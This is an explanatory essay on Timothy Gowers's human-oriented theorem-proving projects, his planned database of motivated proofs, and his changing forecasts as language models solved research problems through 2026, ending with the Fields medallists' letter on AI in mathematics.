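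The program needs the check for dependent numbers to generalize a theorem such as "two sets with 2 elements each have at most 4 elements between them." If it replaced the 2s with variables and left the 4 alone, the proof would no longer work. By tracing the 4 back to 2 + 2, it finds that sets with m and n elements have at most m + n between them.

A standard proof that √2 is irrational shows where such methods run into trouble. The proof uses the fact that every odd number is one less than a multiple of 2. A naive generaliser would replace 2 with n and require every number that is not a multiple of n to be one less than a multiple of n. Among whole numbers greater than 1, only 2 meets this condition, so the new theorem is no more general than the original. Gandhi and colleagues observe that a mathematician would then ask why the proof needs the condition. It needs it only to show that if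 a² is a multiple of n then so is a, which is also true for many other values of n.

This work is human-oriented in that generalising is one of the things people do when looking for a proof, and the program does it by examining what an argument uses. The group wrote the program in the proof assistant Lean, partly to use its large mathematical library, although three years earlier the group had decided to write its own platform from scratch. Lean guarantees that the generalised theorem is true, a guarantee that a language model's suggestion would lack.

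### A database of motivated proofs

By March 2026, when Gowers spoke at the Newton Institute again, the group was also working on the data problem he had described in September. The group plans to build a database of motivated proofs, which could be used to train AI. According to the abstract of his talk, the project has money from the AI for Math Fund of Renaissance Philanthropy, a funding organisation, and XTX Markets, a trading firm.

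Mathematicians have some ordinary reasons for not explaining where their ideas come from. Frieder and colleagues point out that journals limit the length of papers and judge a proof by whether it is correct, so authors condense. Specialists also may not need the explanation. But it can be missing even when the idea is new. Gowers gave the example of the cap-set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a certain kind of grid without any three of them forming a line. Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt solved it using polynomials in a way that seems like magic. They took the idea from a paper by Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach, where it appears in the first lemma with no preparation except a remark in the introduction that the paper uses the polynomial method.

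Deciding what counts as an explanation is harder. Gowers calls an unexplained step a rabbit out of a hat, and in 2022 he hoped to find a finite list of types of move that could generate every motivated proof but no rabbits. In *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?* (Gowers, 2022), he gives a clear case of a rabbit, which is choosing an object that is not in any sense already present in the problem. Other cases were less clear. In May 2022 a member of the group, Matei Mandache, tried to motivate a proof of the intermediate value theorem, which says that a continuous function going from negative to positive must be zero somewhere. Halving the interval repeatedly and keeping the half where the sign changes is natural, but Gowers recorded that Mandache could not fully justify the next idea, looking at the limit of the left-hand ends.

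The database needs a working answer to this question. Contributors will build each proof on a platform that does not let them type in any mathematics. They can select expressions already on the screen, click buttons, choose from short menus, and accept or reject obvious suggestions from the software. Gowers did not want simply to collect mathematicians' accounts of their own discoveries, because people forget where an idea came from within seconds, as they forget dreams, and what is obvious to one person is not to another. Somebody proving Cantor's theorem on the platform could not just enter the set D, but would have to introduce a placeholder for it, work out what it must satisfy and build it from what is already there. The 2013 program did something similar when it put off choosing δ.

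The permitted moves include more than logical deduction. In one of Gowers's examples, the user knows that f(x) = exp(p(x)) for some polynomial p and wants a value z with f(z) = 1. Most mathematicians would think of the intermediate value theorem at once, so the platform should let the user bring it in from the library. It should not allow a result that looks irrelevant and later turns out to be what the proof needs. As a rule of thumb for telling these apart, Gowers proposed that a result is obvious if it is one of the first things ChatGPT suggests when given a fair prompt. When he told ChatGPT only that f was a function on the real numbers and that he wanted f(z) = 1, its second suggestion was the intermediate value theorem.

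Users should also be able to ask a related question, as Pólya advised. They might drop a hypothesis to see whether the result still holds, or try the simplest special case. They should not be allowed to replace a hypothesis with a cleverly chosen weaker one, since that choice could also be a rabbit, an idea that appears without explanation.

In the September 2025 prototype, the user chose a move and a language model carried it out, using a structured list of the variables, hypotheses and goals and a long prompt describing the moves. No proof assistant checked the result, but this did not worry Gowers, because a person would be there throughout to catch mistakes and the looser format might suit ordinary mathematical writing better. The prototype could handle only one set of hypotheses and goals at a time, so it did not yet support generalisations or special cases. He aimed to have an interface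 ready by the end of 2025 and about 1,000 proofs in the database by September 2027. In the March 2026 abstract, he still called the prototype "very preliminary" and said it lacked many features.

The ChatGPT rule will become less reliable as models improve, because a better model may immediately suggest something that no student would find obvious, and the platform would then accept it as motivated. Gowers had foreseen that an unmotivated step might get through this way, and planned to pay moderators to check entries. But if the moderators often have to overrule the model, the project will again rely on human judgment of what is obvious, which the platform was supposed to make less necessary.

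### Did models need this data?

Language models improved sharply before the database existed. In May 2026 Gowers judged that a result ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had found in under two hours would make "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD" (quoted in Logic Matters, *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs*, 2026). In a post that August he wrote that models could prove difficult statements as well as find counterexamples, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. He had predicted in September 2025 that models would plateau before reaching research-level mathematics, but within a year they had passed that point.

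The weak part of his argument was probably the step from the papers to the models. If a model learns only by imitating papers, little in its training teaches it to produce a correct surprising object rather than an incorrect one. But developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, and rewarding correct proofs discourages false ones, however convincing they look. The model also makes its own failed attempts during this training, so it doesn't need mathematicians to write theirs down. Gowers had acknowledged that systems trained this way, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, raised different considerations, but he thought much of his argument still applied to them.

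The more modest claim, that motivated proofs would help, could still be true. Frieder and colleagues had conjectured that a model able to produce them would cope better with unfamiliar problems, partly because it would be less likely to repeat its training data blindly. Their other reason was that requiring motivation limits how much brute-force search a model can do, so its performance depends more on reasoning. That is a good reason to use motivated proofs as a test, but a weaker reason to expect better results from training on them, since a model free to search widely might still solve more problems. To find out, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one on motivated proofs and one on ordinary proofs of the same theorems, and compare them on new problems. In March 2026 the group was still building the platform that would collect the proofs.

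## What did he predict about machines overtaking mathematicians, and what happened?

Well before he lectured on automatic theorem proving, Gowers wrote an essay asking whether mathematics would still exist in 2099. In *Rough Structure and Classification* (2000), which grew out of a 1999 conference in Tel Aviv, he expected computers to become good enough at proving theorems during the twenty-first century to transform pure research. They would begin as helpers, but eventually mathematicians would only have to learn how to use theorem-proving machines well and find interesting applications for them. He doubted that this would still be pure mathematics as people knew it.

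The essay illustrates the helper stage with an imagined conversation. A mathematician asks whether a set containing a fixed proportion of the numbers from 1 to N must include three equally spaced numbers (a, a + d and a + 2d) once N is large enough. The computer replies that it must, because d can be 0. When the mathematician rules that out, the computer suggests induction, which doesn't help, and then gives a set with no equally spaced triple, beginning 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11. Klaus Roth had proved in 1953 that the answer is yes, so the computer isn't discovering anything. It contributes standard methods and examples, and the mathematician decides which are useful.

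In the abstract of his 2015 Dickinson lecture, Gowers wrote that computers would eventually be better than people at mathematics, but he gave no date. In his 2017 abstract for Big Proof, he thought this would probably happen within "a small number of decades". When G-Research interviewed him before its 2022 symposium, he said that computers might put mathematicians out of business.

### Does finding proofs take inspiration?

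The Dickinson abstract also justifies the forecast on the grounds that solving problems does not depend on mysterious flashes of inspiration. If every good idea has an explanation, even one its discoverer has forgotten, then nothing about having ideas rules out a computer having them.

Roger Penrose, who lectured on the same evening as Gowers in London in 2012, had long argued that Gödel's theorem rules out machines overtaking mathematicians. The theorem says that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that this statement is true, so their understanding can't consist of following such rules. The usual reply is that they can see it only if they know the rules are consistent, and nobody could know that about rules complicated enough to describe a human mathematician.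 In any case, a computer could be far better than people at finding proofs without being able to prove every truth.

The number theorist Michael Harris raised a difficulty that is harder to dismiss, though he was not replying to Gowers. In an interview published in 2007 by Thales and Friends, a group interested in mathematics and storytelling, he imagined an android that searches as an automatic prover does. It moves from node to node, somehow measures each one's distance from the goal, and may discover that the first was the closest. A mathematician who returns to an abandoned idea makes formally the same move, but Harris said the mathematician does so for a different reason.

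This objection accepts that the mathematician's reason is not mysterious, but questions whether a search procedure would capture it. Gowers's human-oriented approach tried to capture it, but someone can show that a process has no magic in it and still be far from able to write it down, as Azerbayev's objection in 2022 also implied. Language models learned to find proofs from examples and practice, without anyone having to write the process down, so Gowers could be right about computers even if people never find out how mathematicians get their ideas.

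### The test in May 2026

In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) described an experiment with problems from a paper by the number theorist Mel Nathanson. He chose this kind of paper because a new topic often raises more questions than its author has time to think about, so some are probably not very hard.

The problems concern the sums you get by adding every pair of numbers in a set, including each number with itself. The set {0, 1, 2} gives five different sums, and {0, 1, 3} gives six. A set of k whole numbers gives between 2k − 1 and k(k + 1)/2 different sums, and every count in that range is possible. Nathanson had shown that numbers from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1 are enough to produce every count, and he asked whether smaller numbers would do.

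After 17 minutes ChatGPT found a construction in which the largest number grows only in proportion to k². When k is 20, 2ᵏ − 1 is over a million, while k² is 400. No construction can improve on this, apart from the constant factor, because if the numbers go up to N then the sums go up to 2N, so k(k + 1)/2 different sums are possible only if N is at least about k²/4.

Nathanson's argument in effect combines a run of evenly spaced numbers, which have few different sums, with powers of 2, which have as many as possible. Sets with as many different sums as possible are called Sidon sets. Mathematicians already knew of Sidon sets much more compact than the powers of 2, and ChatGPT used one of them. Gowers thought this idea becomes obvious only after someone has redescribed Nathanson's proof in these terms, and he found it very hard to say whether ChatGPT had done that.

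He then asked about sums of h numbers instead of two, with much less hope of an interesting answer. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had proved results that implied a bound exponential in k for each fixed h. ChatGPT first lowered this to one exponential in k raised to a power slightly above 1/2, which Rajagopal considered a routine modification of his work. When Gowers asked it to go further, it found a bound that grows only like a fixed power of k.

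Rajagopal thought the idea behind this second improvement was original and clever. He had built his sets partly from geometric series such as 1, 4, 16, 64, whose terms soon become enormous. They were useful because their sums rarely coincide, and he could count the coincidences that do occur, such as 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0. ChatGPT started from a collection of much smaller numbers whose short sums never coincide, and for each number u it also included 4u. This gives the coincidence u + u + u + u = 4u + 0 + 0 + 0 without ever-longer chains of powers. The new construction has about half as many of these coincidences as the geometric series, but that was enough. Rajagopal wrote that he would have been very proud to come up with the idea after a week or two of thought.

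When ChatGPT worked on the general problem, it spent about two-thirds of its time writing up the results. Gowers said his own mathematical input was zero. He judged this result good enough for a PhD chapter, but not amazing, because it relied heavily on Rajagopal's ideas. Still, a student would have needed a good deal of time to absorb Rajagopal's paper and find the extension.

He worried about how people would learn to do research. Supervisors often start a student on a fairly gentle open problem, and a model might now solve it first. He acknowledged that students could use models too. In his own collaborations, models had made useful contributions but had not yet produced "game-changing ideas", which is roughly the role of the computer in his imagined conversation of 2000. He was also unsure how far the result applied outside combinatorics. People in combinatorics usually start from a definite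 question, while those in other areas may start from a set of related ideas and have to judge which observations are interesting.

Even so, his forecast now covered years instead of decades. Somebody starting a PhD that autumn would finish in 2029 at the earliest, and he guessed that by then mathematical research would have "changed out of all recognition". In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, posted in July, he wrote that he thought AI would at some point become better than people at every aspect of solving problems, and perhaps also at posing them and building theories. He thought this might happen within two or three years, but unlike people who said it obviously would, he did not rule out a longer period in which mathematicians could still do interesting work with AI's help. When he wrote this, he had twice seen GPT 5.6 Pro solve, in a single attempt, a problem he had thought hard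 about.

### Are models only good at counterexamples?

In early August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. One was in Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. Suppose someone joins every pair of points in a collection with a line in one of k colours. With enough points, there must be a triangle whose sides are all the same colour. OpenAI's model proved that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially in k. Gowers had once worked on this problem and had not necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime.

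Most of the famous results from language models up to then had been examples or counterexamples, including this one, which depends on colourings of many points with no such triangle. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) pointed out that models could also prove difficult general statements, although those results had mostly been less spectacular. He therefore rejected the idea that finding counterexamples was what models were good at.

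He also argued that the logical form of a statement doesn't show whether proving it means finding a counterexample. Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is a number N such that every odd number above N is the sum of three primes. In 1981 Efim Gluskin proved that there is a constant c such that, in every dimension n, some pair of normed spaces (spaces with a notion of length) are at least cn apart, by a standard measure of how different they are. Both statements have the form "something exists that works for every n". Yet mathematicians call Vinogradov's result a theorem, because the hard part was showing that any given large odd number is the sum of three primes, and they call Gluskin's an example, because the hard part was finding the two spaces.

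A talent for existence problems can't explain much by itself either, because such problems come up throughout research. To prove that everything with property P also has property Q, a mathematician may look for a third property that follows from P and implies Q. Although the theorem is a general statement, finding that third property is an existence problem.

Gowers proposed that models have two advantages, wide knowledge and enough speed to make many failed attempts. When looking for an example, a model can quickly test a stock of standard ones or try a random construction. It may have less of an advantage when the best method is to guess, work out why the guess fails and use that to make a better one. That takes judgment about whether an approach is getting anywhere, which Gowers called a "nose" for progress. When he discussed open problems with GPT 5.6 Pro, it often said that it had reduced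 his question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after five such reductions had led to no obvious progress.

This is a weaker form of his old argument about search. He no longer doubted that computers could find hard proofs, but he thought people might keep an advantage for a while on problems whose search trees are too deep and have too many branches even for a fast computer. His evidence was mainly his own conversations and the reactions of experts, who were often amazed by a solution and then found that its approach wasn't very new. He said this was not a scientific answer. He suggested a better test using weaker models that had seen less of the mathematical literature, so that researchers could tell an original idea from a borrowed one. He would be convinced that models had overcome this limitation if one produced a proof that surprised him as much as the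 2016 solution of the cap-set problem.

### From Navier–Stokes to the Riemann hypothesis

In September OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Open letters and declarations about the future of mathematics were already appearing, and Loh (2026) wrote in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* that they became more intense after the announcement.

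On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of papers. The number theorist Frank Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, put the number at over 700, while Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, referred to 372. Calegari called the release a watershed and said some of the ideas were tremendous, but he also found the papers "atrociously written", criticised how they credited earlier work, and said that some were wrong. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (2026), a draft plan for the Netherlands from late November, Brune and van Erven listed both the forced and unforced Navier–Stokes problems (fluid flow with and without an outside force) among the year's results.

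The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Dating from 1859, it says that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line, which has many consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a more general version. The proof takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At dinner the night before, someone had asked Aaronson whether such a proof was still several years away, and he had advised against being sure of such things. AI had already proved that the zeros could be no more than 3/8 away from the line.

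The models helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is a statement about every nontrivial zero of the zeta function. This is much stronger evidence than Gowers had in August that models can do more than find counterexamples. It does not settle the question about "nose", because a proof can be correct without using the kind of surprising but natural idea he was looking for.

Gowers correctly predicted that machines would gain on mathematicians, but they did so faster than he expected. His 2000 essay allowed a century for machines to overtake mathematicians, and his 2017 abstract allowed a few decades, but models were solving famous open problems within nine years of that abstract. His September 2025 forecast that progress would plateau was less accurate than either.

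### Swallowing the bitter lesson

In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, posted on 17 September 2026, Gowers wrote that language models could now prove interesting theorems without his group's insights into how people prove them, so "one of the main motivations for our work has disappeared". The group had always known this might happen, he wrote, but the speed had surprised them, and they had to accept the bitter lesson.

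He had come close to saying this in July, when he wrote that one of his main hopes had been to extend the range of problems computers could solve, but "that ship has sailed now". This saddened him. He still saw value in the group's work but admitted it had become "a tougher sell".

In September he described the value of understanding how people find proofs as intellectual. He thought it would still be very interesting even if mathematicians could use language models as black boxes, but left the full argument for another post. His August analysis suggests a practical use as well, because if some problems need ruthless pruning of the search, it would help to know how people do it. That use depends on models failing to learn such pruning by themselves, and Gowers thought they might well learn it within a year or two.

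He mentioned the group partly to answer the suspicion that he was biased in favour of AI, saying that its fate, if anything, gave him a reason to be against AI. He also disclosed that he had contacts in OpenAI's mathematics team, early access to some of the company's models and free use of the Pro versions, but said the company had never paid him.

### The medallists' letter

The letter he declined to sign came from 25 other Fields Medal winners. Tao (2026), one of the first signatories, published it on 11 September in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that language models can solve major problems in many fields, but they object to AI companies using mathematical problems as a benchmark, which they say harms both the science and the people who do it. They argue that solving problems is a tool for reaching the primary goal of "conceptual understanding and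 insight", and that companies could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop if they produce true-or-false answers faster and faster.

Much of this is persuasive. A hard problem can be valuable because of what people invent while failing to solve it, and they may never invent it if the answer arrives first. Gowers gave an example from his childhood. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. The differences between successive cubes begin 7, 19, 37, 61. The differences between those are 12, 18, 24, and the next differences are always 6. He found that something similar happens for every power. This did not prove Fermat's theorem, but he later understood the topic much better than if a teacher had told him about it. His worry in May about gentle problems for new PhD students and Calegari's complaints about the October papers also support the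 letter.

The letter had more than 7,000 signatures by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians might likewise have to work together to interpret what an AI system produces.

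Gowers objected to the letter's account of what mathematics is for. His essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, written about 25 years earlier, had described a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who mainly want understanding and value problems as a route to it. He thought mathematics had benefited from having both, and he did not want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. He agreed that mathematics was in a crisis, and he feared that the community might become bitterly divided over it.

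Gowers's view of the danger to shared knowledge was close to that of the signatories. In July he had asked readers to imagine a pandemic that killed all mathematicians and nobody else. The literature would survive, but it would take decades to learn how to use it again. He feared that AI could slowly have the same effect if people stopped spending the years it takes to become an expert. He was less attached to the custom of crediting each theorem to the person who proved it. He thought that if one person got a model to solve an important problem and another explained the solution so that others could learn from it, the second should get most of the credit. He also thought it was difficult to defend the old way of working on the grounds that it is enjoyable, since that would mean holding back mathematics for the pleasure of a tiny fraction of the world's population.

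In another letter that September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society asked its president, Paul Nurse, to declare an AI "emergency" (Luckhurst 2026, *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*). The Society held a meeting on mathematics and AI in late October. Ben Green and Jon Keating of Oxford convened it, and more than 750 people followed online (Plus Maths, *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*). It is unclear whether Gowers spoke there. His most recent documented lecture on the subject is the one he gave at the Newton Institute in March 2026.
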